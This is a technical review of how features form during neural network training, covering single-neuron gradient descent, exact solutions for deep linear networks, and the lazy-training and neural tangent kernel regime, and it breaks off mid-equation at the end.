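# How features emerge and sharpen during neural network training

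## What a feature is and how gradient descent changes one

In feature learning, a neural network develops internal detectors for properties of its input as it trains. An image classifier starts from random numbers and ends with units that respond to vertical edges or to the colour red. A language model ends with internal states that respond to positive sentiment or to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody writes these detectors by hand, and for most tasks nobody could. To illustrate the difficulty, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, invite the reader to try writing a function that distinguishes cats from dogs from pixel values alone. The training procedure that produces the detectors is simple enough to follow by hand in a very small case.

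### One neuron, one step

Take a network with a single hidden neuron:

f(x) = a·σ(w·x)

The input x is a list of numbers, here two. Training can change the weights, which are a list w of the same length as x and a single number a. The neuron multiplies each entry of x by the matching entry of w, adds the products to get w·x, and applies an activation function σ to the sum. The usual choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron then multiplies the result by the output weight a. Practical networks have thousands of such neurons arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its input.

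Suppose the correct answer for x is y. The residual r = y − f(x) is the part of the answer that the network does not yet predict, and the loss, here ½r², turns it into a single measure of error. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple η of the gradient, where η is the learning rate, and repeats. For this network, as long as w·x is positive, one step amounts to

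w ← w + η·r·a·x

a ← a + η·r·(w·x)

If w·x is negative, the ReLU is flat and outputs zero, so neither weight moves. As η shrinks, the sequence of steps approaches a smooth curve called gradient flow, which obeys the differential equation dw/dt = r·a·x. Most of the theory concerns gradient flow because calculus applies to it directly.

For example, let x = (1, 0) and y = 1, and start with small weights, w = (0.03, 0.04) and a = 0.05. The output is 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015, so the residual is 0.9985 and the loss is 0.4985. With η = 0.1, the first entry of w increases by 0.1 × 0.9985 × 0.05, or about 0.005, and the second doesn't change because the second input is zero. The output weight increases by about 0.003. After the step, w = (0.035, 0.04) and a = 0.053. The loss has barely fallen, to 0.4981, but the angle between w and x has dropped from 53 degrees to 49. Repeating the same step gives the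 following.

| Steps | Cosine between w and x | Length of w | Output (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0015 | 0.499 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.053 | 0.0019 | 0.498 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.011 | 0.489 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.068 | 0.434 |
| 34 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.107 |
| 44 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.004 |

By step 20 the weights point almost exactly along x, but the output is only 7% of its target. Nearly all of the fall in the loss comes afterwards, as w turns only slightly and more than triples in length. The small initial weights matter here. If training starts in the same direction but with weights twenty times larger, w = (0.6, 0.8) and a = 1, the first step turns w by less than two degrees and cuts the loss by a quarter.

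### Three things that go by the name "feature"

In this network, it makes no difference whether "feature" refers to the direction of w, the neuron's output, or the property of the input that decides the answer (a large first entry), but in larger networks it does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticise researchers for using the word both for a component inside the model and for a property of the input. They separate the two with terms from the philosophy of mind, calling the internal thing that carries information the vehicle and what the information is about the content. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) considered three definitions without committing to one: any function of the input, a concept that humans understand, or a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. Four years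 later, Simon and colleagues still list a formal definition among the field's open problems. They find more agreement on feature *learning*, which requires, at the least, that the hidden activations for a given input change from their values at initialisation.

Theorists of small networks usually use "feature" to mean the direction of a neuron's input weight vector, w. This is the easiest kind of feature to measure. One computes the cosine of the angle between w and a direction known to be useful, and separately the length of w. Researchers know the useful direction in synthetic data because they planted it, but nobody can say in advance what it is for photographs or text. For a neuron deep inside a network, the input is the previous layer's activations, so the weights give a direction in the space of those activations rather than of pixels or words.

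That leads to the meaning most common in work on large models, a direction in activation space. The activations of a layer are the list of its neurons' outputs for one input. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) sets out the usual assumption, which is that this list is a weighted sum:

activations(x) = f₁(x)·φ₁ + f₂(x)·φ₂ + …

Each φ is a fixed direction, and each coefficient f(x) measures how strongly the corresponding pattern is present in x. Researchers moved from studying single neurons to studying directions because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A layer may also hold more features than it has neurons, along nearly perpendicular directions. To find these directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. A feature is then a dictionary entry, with a direction and a record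 of the inputs on which it is active. The experimenter's settings partly determine how finely the dictionary divides patterns, and Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct division.

The remaining meaning of "feature" is a property of the input that the network's output depends on. The standard tool for finding one is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the property from the activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Alain and Bengio with an influential early use of linear probes in 2017, and warns that a powerful probe may learn the task by itself instead of revealing what was already in the activations. Even a modest probe shows only that the information is present, not that the output depends on it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) demonstrates this in vision transformers that count objects in an image.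 In the middle layers, the activations at the objects' positions influenced the model's answer, although probes could barely predict the count from them. In the final layer, probes easily predicted the count from the activations at those positions, but these activations had no influence on the answer.

So a probe needs to be paired with an intervention that removes or alters the information, to test whether the output changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites an earlier intervention experiment in which probe accuracy did not track how much the task relied on the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as something that must both predict a concept and bear causally on it. Some internal directions may also concern what the network is about to output, and probing for input properties would miss them; *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024)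 suggests "reach arm" as an analogy.

A strong direction in activation space doesn't always represent a property that matters a great deal to the output. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes networks trained on tasks in which every input feature determined exactly one output, so all the features played equivalent roles. The activations still represented simple features more strongly than complex ones, and features learned early more strongly than those learned late. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), reports that pretraining a network on the hard feature narrowed the gap, although learning order did not account for all of it. When a feature is strongly represented during training, some of that strength may therefore come from the network having learned it early.

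### Direction, length and the central claim

Any weight vector is a length multiplied by a direction, and gradient flow acts on the two differently. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, apply this split to the weights of each neuron. For w alone, in the one-neuron network, it reads

speed of turning = (a·r / ‖w‖) × (the part of x perpendicular to w)

speed of lengthening = a·r × (the part of x along w)

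where ‖w‖ is the length, or norm, of w. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, use a further fact about ReLU networks: under gradient flow a² − ‖w‖² never changes. In the worked example both a and ‖w‖ start at 0.05, so they stay equal (very nearly so, with finite steps) and the ratio a/‖w‖ stays at 1. The speed of turning therefore does not depend on how small the weights are. The speed of lengthening is proportional to the current length, as with compound interest. Make the starting weights a thousand times smaller and w turns towards x just as quickly, but it needs many more doublings before the output is noticeable. This is where the gap between turning and growing comes from, at least in this simplest case.

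With many training examples, gradient descent moves w in the direction of the average of r·x over the examples that activate the neuron, multiplied by a. The inputs that the network currently gets most wrong therefore have the most influence. A direction is useful if a neuron pointing that way would produce outputs that correlate with the residual, so the useful directions change as other neurons reduce the residual.

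The central claim about how features form is that gradient descent first turns weights towards directions that reduce the loss, while the weights are still too small to affect the output much, and then amplifies the weights that point in those directions. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) calls this "align then fit". The two stages overlap. In the table above, w more than doubles in length during the ten steps in which it does most of its turning. Its second entry never changes, so the cosine rises only because the first entry grows. Turning and growing are two descriptions of the same motion, and the claim is that the turning is mostly finished before the growing is.

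The early directions suit the residual at the time, but they are not guaranteed to be good in the long run. Boursier and Flammarion construct a simple dataset on which early alignment leaves the network stuck at a point where it has not fitted the data, even with more neurons or longer training.

The claim would be weakened if neurons grew large while still pointing in roughly their random starting directions, and turned only later. It would also be weakened if the directions that align early were no more likely than others to grow, or if interventions in a large model showed that the output depends strongly on some property before any stable direction for it exists. Training is also known to succeed without any of this, when the weights barely move relative to their size and the network fits the data with the features it started with. This limits where the claim applies but does not refute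 it, and how much of ordinary training the claim covers is an empirical question.

### Equations and checkpoints

Evidence on these questions comes partly from mathematics. The rule that changes the weights is fully known, and every weight and gradient can be recorded, so Simon and colleagues argue that a theory is hard to develop because training is complex, not because it is hidden. In a small enough network, a theorist can solve the equations, or at least bound the solution, and derive what happens when one thing changes, such as the size of the initial weights. Observing a large model doesn't give that kind of control. But the networks studied this way are very small. Kunin and colleagues say the main limitation of their theory is that it covers only two-layer networks, and they concede that loss curves in practice often lack the visible steps it predicts. *Compressive Sensing* (2026),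 an overview that covers early alignment in two-layer ReLU networks, says that extending the analysis to deeper networks is still largely an open problem.

The other source is measurement on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. A researcher looks for a feature in each copy and follows it from one to the next. This works on the models people actually use, but researchers no longer know the useful directions beforehand and have to estimate them with a dictionary or a probe. Length is also harder to interpret, because a longer weight vector in a large model need not mean a stronger feature. Doubling w and halving a leaves the one-neuron network's output unchanged. If a normalisation layer (a component that rescales activations to a standard size) follows the weights, their overall scale does not affect the output.

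The two sources therefore have to be checked against each other, and this check is somewhat biased against the central claim. A weak feature is hard to separate from noise, so its estimated direction will tend to change from one checkpoint to the next even if its true direction settled long before. Imprecise measurement alone could therefore produce an apparent counterexample, in which a feature's direction seems to settle only as the feature gets stronger.

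## Linear networks and the S-shaped learning curve, from 2013

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived a formula for the state of a deep linear network at any moment in training in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013). Deep linear networks have several layers of weights but no activation function between them. They are much larger than the one-neuron example, but the formula removes the need to simulate training one step at a time, as that example required.

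In a linear network with one hidden layer, a matrix W₁ turns the input x into hidden activations W₁x, and a matrix W₂ turns those into the output W₂W₁x. A single matrix equal to W₂W₁ would give the same output, so the hidden layer doesn't let the network compute anything new, but it does change how the network learns. Gradient descent adjusts the two matrices separately, and the gradient of each contains the other, so the weights follow nonlinear equations even though the output is linear in the input. Activation functions can't cause a plateau or a sudden drop in the loss here, because the network has none. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, urge theorists to explain as much as they can with layering before they turn to activation functions.

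### Splitting the data into modes

Under gradient flow with squared error, a linear network's training depends on the data only through two matrices. One holds the average product of every pair of inputs, and the other holds the average product of every output with every input. Two datasets with the same matrices would produce the same training run, even if their individual examples differed. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli assume whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The first matrix is then the identity, and everything the network can learn is in the second, the input-output correlation matrix Σ.

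The singular value decomposition rewrites any such table as a sum:

Σ = s₁·q₁p₁ᵀ + s₂·q₂p₂ᵀ + …

Each p is a pattern across the inputs, each q is a pattern across the outputs, and the singular value s measures how strongly the two go together in the data. Each term of the sum is called a mode. The input patterns are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output patterns. If the weights already line up with these patterns, the gradient for each mode does not depend on the others, and a large system of coupled equations separates into small independent ones. From 2018, theorists studied how the weights come to line up.

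### The equation for one mode

For a single mode, let a be the strength with which the first layer passes the input pattern to the hidden layer, and b the strength with which the second layer turns it into the output pattern. The network's version of the mode has strength u = ab, the target is s, and the loss is ½(s − ab)². Gradient flow gives

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

By the product rule, u changes at the rate (a² + b²)(s − u). If the two layers start equal, they stay equal, so a² + b² = 2u and

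du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the logistic equation, familiar from biology as a model of a population growing towards a limit. While u is small, s − u is close to s, and u grows exponentially at rate 2s. As u approaches s, the growth dies away. From a starting value u₀, the solution is

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)·e^(−2st))

and u reaches half of s at time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s).

If two modes start from u₀ = 0.001, one with s = 3 and the other with s = 1, the stronger mode reaches half its target at ln(2999)/6 ≈ 1.33 and the weaker at ln(999)/2 ≈ 3.45. In a one-layer network, each mode has a single weight that obeys du/dt = s − u, so both modes reach half their targets at ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The table gives u as a share of its target.

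| Time | Two layers, s = 3 | Two layers, s = 1 | One layer, either mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 39% |
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 73% | 2% | 78% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

In the one-layer network, the stronger mode moves three times as fast but has three times as far to go, so both modes finish at the same time. Multiplying two layers makes each mode grow in proportion to its current size, at a rate set by its strength s. This change produces both the S-shaped curve and the order in which the modes appear.

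One unit of time here is 1/η steps of gradient descent. The one-neuron network of the previous section is nearly a case of the formula, with s = 1 and u₀ = 0.0015. The formula puts the halfway point of the network's output between steps 32 and 33, and the actual output at step 34 was 0.54.

The rise looks more sudden when the starting value is smaller. Nam's Oxford thesis, *Inductive Bias from Layerwise Structure and Backpropagation in Neural Networks* (2024), separates the wait before a mode becomes visible from the time it then takes to rise. The rise from 10% to 90% of the target takes ln(81)/(2s), or 2.2 time units for s = 1, whatever the starting value. Starting a thousand times smaller adds about 3.45 units to the wait for the same mode, so the rise takes up less of the whole run. The modes also overlap less with a smaller starting value. In the example, the stronger mode reaches 90%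 at 1.70, before the weaker one reaches 10% at 2.35.

More layers exaggerate the effect. With N equal layers, the same derivation gives du/dt = N·u^(2 − 2/N)·(s − u). This is the one-layer equation for N = 1 and the logistic equation for N = 2. For N = 3, the early growth rate is proportional to u^(4/3) instead of u, so a small starting value delays learning more. Starting from u₀ = 0.001 with three layers, the two modes reach half their targets at about 3.1 and 9.1.

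### Broad categories before fine ones

Children generally learn broad categories before narrow ones. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, used the formula to explain why a network would do the same. An earlier simulation had shown this pattern in a nonlinear network. As the network learned facts about living things, its hidden activations separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items.

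In their small example, the network has to predict the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The animals can move. Each item also has a property of its own: the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. With two more properties (all four items grow, and the plants have roots), the modes are easy to work out by hand. The table sums over the four items instead of averaging, and every mode starts from 0.001.

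| What the mode distinguishes | Strength s | Time to half of s | Final contribution to "salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (what all four share) | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.49 | +0.25 |
| Animals from plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.15 | +0.25 |
| Canary from salmon | 1 | 3.45 | −0.50 |
| Oak from rose | 1 | 3.45 | 0 |

The distinction between animals and plants is stronger than the one between canary and salmon because it accounts for more of the table, so the network learns it earlier. Saxe and colleagues generalised this with artificial data. In their model, each property passes down an evolutionary tree, with a small chance of changing along each branch, and the items are the tips of the tree. They calculated that the modes of such data follow the branches, with larger singular values for broader splits. Putting these values into the logistic formula gives the order of learning seen in the nonlinear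 network. A one-layer network given the same data learns all the distinctions at nearly the same time.

The last column of the table implies that the network will temporarily predict that salmon can fly, although it never sees a flying salmon and the correct answer is 0. The network learns early that living things, and animals in particular, sometimes fly, and learns only later what separates a salmon from a canary. Its prediction that salmon can fly climbs to about 0.38 near time 2.6 and then sinks back to zero. Saxe and colleagues call this an illusory correlation and compare it to children's belief that worms have bones, which nobody taught them. The total error falls throughout, while the error on this one fact rises and then falls. In a one-layer network the contributions cancel at every moment, so this error never appears.

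The solution also describes the hidden layer. Each mode has a direction in the hidden layer's activation space, and an item's activation along that direction is √u times the item's entry in the input pattern p. The random initialization determines how these directions are oriented relative to the hidden neurons. The directions are features in the activation-space sense. Training amplifies the activations along them but doesn't rotate them, because the theory assumes that the weights are already aligned.

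The equation establishes that the network learns statistically stronger distinctions first, meaning those with larger singular values. A broad distinction need not have a larger singular value than a fine one, so Saxe and colleagues' description of broad-to-fine learning as an inevitable consequence of training deep networks on hierarchical data is a little too strong as a general statement. They themselves construct a hierarchy whose middle-level categories are strongly dissimilar to one another. The middle-level distinctions then have the largest singular values, and the network would learn to tell birds from fish before animals from plants.

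Some distinctions are too weak for the network to learn at all. In another of their models, a category is a group of items that tend to share a group of properties, surrounded by random noise. Whether the network finds it depends on a single number, which they call coherence:

C = SNR × (items in category × properties in category) / √(all items × all properties)

SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much more often the properties occur inside the category than outside it. The network does not learn the category when C ≤ 1. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has C ≈ 1.26 when SNR is 1, just over the threshold. So a fairly small group can become a feature if its members share enough properties. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) cites the semantic theory and also focuses on the statistics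 of the data, specifically how often words occur together.

### Parts that need one another

The S-curve can also arise in nonlinear networks, whenever a task needs several parts of the network to be right at once. An attention head, the component with which a language model reads information from earlier words, has four matrices. The query and key matrices determine where to read, and the value and output matrices determine what to pass on. If three of them are still close to random, improving the fourth hardly reduces the loss, so its gradient is weak. Any improvement in one strengthens the gradients of the others, so learning speeds up.

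A small case shows what this means for direction and length. Suppose the network is a product of two vectors, g·hᵀ, and the target is a single mode, s·qpᵀ, with p and q of length 1. Gradient flow on half the squared error gives

dg/dt = s(p·h)q − ‖h‖²g

The first term adds to g along the useful direction q, in proportion to h's component along p. The second term shrinks all of g, including the useful part. The equation for h has the same form. If g and h start out random and moderately large in many dimensions, nearly all of each is useless, so the loss first falls as the useless parts shrink. It then stalls while the useful parts are still small, and falls again once they have made each other grow. The cosine between g and q rises during training because the useful part grows and the useless part shrinks. In the one-neuron network, it rose only because the useful part grew.

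Nam calls the general mechanism the dynamical feedback principle: the size of each layer sets the speed at which the other layers change. He illustrates it with a network in which each input xᵢ has its own pair of weights, so that the output is the sum of aᵢbᵢxᵢ. If the inputs are independent with mean zero, and Sᵢ is the correct value of aᵢbᵢ, then

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ·E[xᵢ²]·(Sᵢ − aᵢbᵢ)

and the same with a and b exchanged. E[xᵢ²] is the average squared size of the input. The rate of compounding is now 2Sᵢ·E[xᵢ²], and Sᵢ·E[xᵢ²] is the correlation between the input and the target. An input can therefore come first because it has a large effect on the answer or because it varies a lot. Nam plots three inputs with equal effects and with variances of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. In the one-layer model all three start to rise at once, at different speeds. With two layers, the first is complete while the next is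 still negligible.

There is some evidence that the principle predicts timing in nonlinear networks. Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on a set of parity tasks, each of which requires determining whether the number of ones among a few particular input bits is odd or even. Some tasks come up far more often than others. Their theoretical model is again a sum of aₖbₖ terms, but it replaces the raw inputs with ready-made functions that each solve one task. After they calibrated the model on the first task alone, it closely tracked the network's sudden improvements on the later ones.

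This is good evidence about timing and much weaker evidence about how features form. The ReLU network had to learn which bits were relevant, whereas the theorists built the solutions into the model. Nam argues that the two match because progress compounds at very different speeds on different tasks, so the real network learns them almost separately, as the model assumes. That seems plausible when task frequencies differ widely, but less so when tasks of similar frequency compete for the same neurons.

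### What the solution assumes

The exact formula for a mode holds only when the inputs are whitened, the weights are aligned with the modes, and the initial weights are small and equal across layers. Later work has relaxed these conditions to different degrees.

Nam's inputs are independent but can have different variances, so they need not be whitened. An appendix to *Exact solutions* also allows correlated inputs, as long as the correlations follow the same patterns as the modes. If they don't, the modes interact and the separate logistic equations no longer hold exactly. Pixels and words are correlated, and their correlations may not follow the modes' patterns.

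The original support for the alignment assumption came mostly from simulations. The 2013 paper compared its predicted curves with those of linear networks that started from small random weights, and with those of a network that used tanh activations (a smooth S-shaped function in place of the ReLU). The random starting weights were not aligned with the modes, but the curves were still close to the formula. Evidently the weights aligned early enough for the assumption to cause little error, although simulations can't show how generally this happens.

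Linearity is a harder assumption to drop. Simon and colleagues report that analyses of deep linear networks still typically use gradient flow, simplifying assumptions about the data and carefully chosen starting weights. Across many such analyses, they consistently find that these networks learn some components of a task before others. Greater depth, smaller starting weights, weight decay and the noise from training on small batches all strengthen this tendency. One way to extend the analysis to nonlinear networks is to build them from linear pieces. For any given input, a ReLU network is linear once the set of active neurons is fixed. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) studies ReLU networks by calculating how linear modules of this kind learn.

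The assumption of a small, equal start turns out to combine two conditions that matter in different ways. Write c for a² − b², which gradient flow keeps constant. The equation for one mode, without assuming equal layers, is

du/dt = √(c² + 4u²)·(s − u)

With c = 0 this is the logistic equation. If c is positive and much larger than 2s, the square root is nearly constant and u follows the one-layer equation, only faster. The learning curve is then no longer S-shaped, although the network still has two layers and the same data. The larger layer hardly changes, and nearly all the learning happens in the smaller one. The 2013 paper had already solved this unequal case for a single mode.

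For whole matrices, the corresponding condition is that W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ equals a number λ times the identity. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé and colleagues, 2024) is among the papers that solve the training exactly under this condition, for networks with as many outputs as inputs, and its solution doesn't need small weights. As Nam and colleagues summarise these results, a small λ gives nonlinear dynamics similar to the mode-by-mode kind even when the weights start large, while a large λ gives nearly linear dynamics in which only the layer with smaller weights trains. Starting with large weights does shorten the wait, because u₀ is no longer tiny compared with s, but whether the layers amplify each other depends on the balance between them as well as on their overall size.

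## When training changes features and when it barely does, from 2018

A network can fit its training data while its features stay almost as they were at initialisation. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that this happens to networks with a standard scaling of the weights as their hidden layers become infinitely wide. The result challenged the study of how features form, because practical networks are wide, and if their features hardly move, the turning and growing described so far might matter only in narrow ones.

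### Training as a kernel method

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel method predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to each training example. Any fixed list of features φ(x) gives a kernel, K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). The method learns how much weight to put on each feature but never changes the features.

Gradient descent on a neural network can take the same form. Suppose a training step raises the output for x′. Each weight θ moves in proportion to ∂f(x′)/∂θ, which is how strongly that weight affects the output for x′. The output for another input x then changes in proportion to the sum, over all weights, of ∂f(x)/∂θ · ∂f(x′)/∂θ. Jacot and colleagues call this sum the neural tangent kernel. With N training examples and squared error, gradient flow gives

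df(x)/dt = (1/N)·[K(x, x₁)·r₁ + … + K(x, x_N)·r_N]

where rᵢ is the residual on example i. The equation is exact for every network, but K normally changes during training because the derivatives depend on the weights. The equation for a single mode in the previous section, du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u), is a case of it. There a² + b² is the tangent kernel, and its growth produces the S-curve.

Jacot and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinite width, K starts from a value that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights, and then stays constant. A two-layer network with m neurons shows why:

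f(x) = (1/√m)·[a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x)]

At initialisation the terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is around √m and the output is around 1. Training can change every term in the direction that helps, and these changes add up. If each term changes by δ, the output changes by √m·δ. Changing the output by 1 therefore requires δ = 1/√m, or 0.01 with 10,000 neurons, so the network can fit the data while each neuron barely changes.

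In a simulation with a four-layer network, the kernel grew visibly over 200 steps at width 500 and stayed almost fixed at width 10,000. With a fixed kernel, the error splits into separate patterns across the data, each decaying exponentially at its own rate. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues estimated the three largest rates as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The error along the first pattern halves in about 15 units of time, and along the second in about 640. A network with fixed features can thus learn some things long before others, so a consistent order of learning is not by itself evidence that features are changing. A plateau followed by an accelerating rise is better evidence, because a fixed kernel can't produce one under gradient flow.

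### The case for the kernel view

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck. With a fixed kernel, training becomes a convex problem in the network's outputs, and it reaches a global minimum if the kernel is positive definite (meaning that every pattern of errors shrinks at a nonzero rate). Jacot and colleagues proved that the limiting kernel has this property for inputs on a sphere, given at least two layers and a non-polynomial activation function. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes how statisticians use the corresponding kernel method to study a wide network's performance on new data. According to Simon and colleagues, such calculations accurately predict the average test error of linearised networks and help to explain why typical networks tend to learn simple functions.

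The scaling that makes wide networks behave like this is also close to ordinary practice. Even Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), who criticize the kernel view in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, accept that this scaling is essentially mandatory for very large networks with more than two layers if the initial weights are independent with mean zero, because otherwise the initial gradients explode or vanish. By this argument, networks should behave more like kernel methods as they grow.

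Some support also comes from language models. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, is nearly linear in the weights. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) hypothesises that the same is true of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

### Scale rather than width

Chizat and colleagues replied that infinite width is only one way to get this behaviour, which they named lazy training. It occurs whenever the output can change as much as training requires before the weights have moved far in relative terms, so even a model with two weights can train this way.

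Take u = ab again, with a = b, and suppose the target is 1 above the starting output. If both weights start at 10, the product has to go from 100 to 101, so each weight grows by only 0.5%. If they start at 0.01, each has to grow a hundredfold.

| Starting value of a and b | Value at the end of training | Tangent kernel a² + b², start to end | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.05 | 200 to 202 | 0.005 |
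| 1 | 1.41 | 2 to 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.02 to 2.02 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1.00005 | 0.0002 to 2.0002 | 5,000 |

The last column is the general criterion that Chizat and colleagues derive for squared error:

κ = (initial residual) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the first derivative)²

The derivatives are of the network's output with respect to its weights. If κ is much smaller than 1, the loss can fall a long way before the first derivatives change noticeably, so the network stays close to its linear approximation. For u = ab, the second derivative has size 1 and the squared first derivative is a² + b², so κ is the residual divided by the tangent kernel. A small κ is sufficient but not necessary for lazy training, so a large κ doesn't prove that features will change.

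Multiplying the output by a constant α has a similar effect to using larger weights. With a = b = 1 and α = 100, ab has to change by only 0.01, and each weight again grows by 0.5%. In general, κ falls as 1/α, as long as the initial output stays bounded. Chizat and colleagues ensure this by subtracting the initial output, or by pairing neurons so that their outputs cancel at the start.

Simon and colleagues repeat one of their experiments with a network of 200 ReLU neurons, trained to imitate a network of three. With α = 0.1, the weight vectors grow and gather around the directions of the three target neurons. With α = 30, the weights barely move, although the loss still falls. In a 100-dimensional version with 50 neurons and 1,000 examples, Chizat and colleagues found that test error rose with the size of the initial weights, then levelled off at the error of the linearised model.

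The effect of width depends on the factor in front of the sum over neurons. With 1/√m, the bound on κ shrinks as m grows. With 1/m, coordinated changes of size δ alter the output by only δ, so each neuron has to move a substantial distance at any width. Even an infinitely wide network can therefore learn features with this scaling.

### Balance between layers and the maximal update parameterisation

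Layers of unequal size can also make a network lazy, as the previous section showed for linear networks. *Get rich quick* (2024) finds that nonlinear networks, by contrast, can learn features faster from an unbalanced start, if it makes the earlier layers learn faster. The kernel of a single ReLU neuron suggests a reason. For two inputs that both activate the neuron, it is

K(x, x′) = (w·x)(w·x′) + a²·(x·x′)

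and it is zero if either input fails to activate it. Suppose a starts large and w small. The second term dominates, and a hardly changes. In a linear network that would leave the kernel nearly constant. In a ReLU network w turns quickly, at a rate proportional to a/‖w‖, and as it turns it changes which inputs activate the neuron. The kernel changes with them. In experiments, starts of this kind made the early layers of image networks easier to interpret, reduced the number of examples needed to learn hierarchical data, and shortened the delay before grokking.

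In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), Yang and Hu worked out how every layer of a deep network can keep learning as the width n grows. With the standard scaling, a learning rate of 1/√n makes the logits (the raw outputs, before conversion to probabilities) grow by a factor of about √n after one step, or about 100 at a width of 10,000. A learning rate small enough to prevent this leaves the hidden features fixed in the infinite-width limit. Yang and Hu instead divide the logits by √n and keep the learning rate constant. The initial output then tends to zero, but this does no harm because the residual is still large and the first step already changes the features. They also rescale the first layer so that it learns too.

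The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, updates each weight matrix as much as possible without making the activations or logits blow up. Networks don't have to become lazier as they grow, because this happens under one rule for scaling the weights and learning rates, and engineers can choose a different rule.

A similar choice arises with depth in residual networks, where each layer adds its output to a running total. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) compares ways of scaling these outputs in networks trained with the Scion optimiser. Feature learning is complete and stable only when each layer's contribution shrinks as 1/depth. With 1/√depth, the network approaches its linear approximation as it gets deeper. In a small language model, 1/depth scaling also gave the lowest loss overall, although the comparison used a single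 random seed.

### Lazy and ordinary training on photographs

To test whether practical networks are lazy, Chizat and colleagues trained two standard image networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories. They widened the networks seven- or eightfold. To make training lazy, they multiplied the output by α = 10⁷ and divided the loss by α². They then checked whether the ReLU neurons were active for the same inputs after training as before, and on average 100% were.

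| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy training | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, lazy training | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Random features | not given | 84.2% |
| Hand-designed features | not given | 82.3% |

The networks that performed well were clearly not lazy, but the gap of about 30 points overstates the value of learned features. The lazy networks had enough weights to fit the training data and still got only 55–61% of it right. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a badly conditioned problem, in which some patterns in the error decay far too slowly. They note that another group reached 77.4% with a linearised network designed to avoid this. The methods in the last two rows of the table also use fixed features, without the altered copies of training images that researchers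 often add. Ordinary training beats the better of them by 5 to 7 points. The networks are small by current standards, and the experiment doesn't measure how lazy a large language model is during pretraining.

### When learned features help

Fixed features do well if the initial kernel already suits the task by giving inputs with the same answer high similarity. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that when the initial kernel is a poor match, feature learning can greatly reduce the number of examples needed because it moves the kernel towards the target. At small initialisation, some of this movement comes before the loss falls. The same reasoning helps explain lazy fine-tuning. A pretrained model's kernel depends on its features from pretraining, so later training can succeed without changing them much. If the hypothesis about reinforcement learning is right,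 there is a limit to how much the model learns at that stage that is new, but this explains little about how the features first formed.

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculate exactly when learned features help in a simple case. They take one step of gradient descent in a very wide linear network, scaled so that features can change, and freeze the result. They then fit a predictor to the activations of one layer by ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and compare it with a predictor fitted to the activations from before the step. With n examples and D-dimensional inputs, the similarity of two inputs in layer ℓ goes from x·x′/D to

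x·x′/D + η²·d·g(x)·g(x′), with d = ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6

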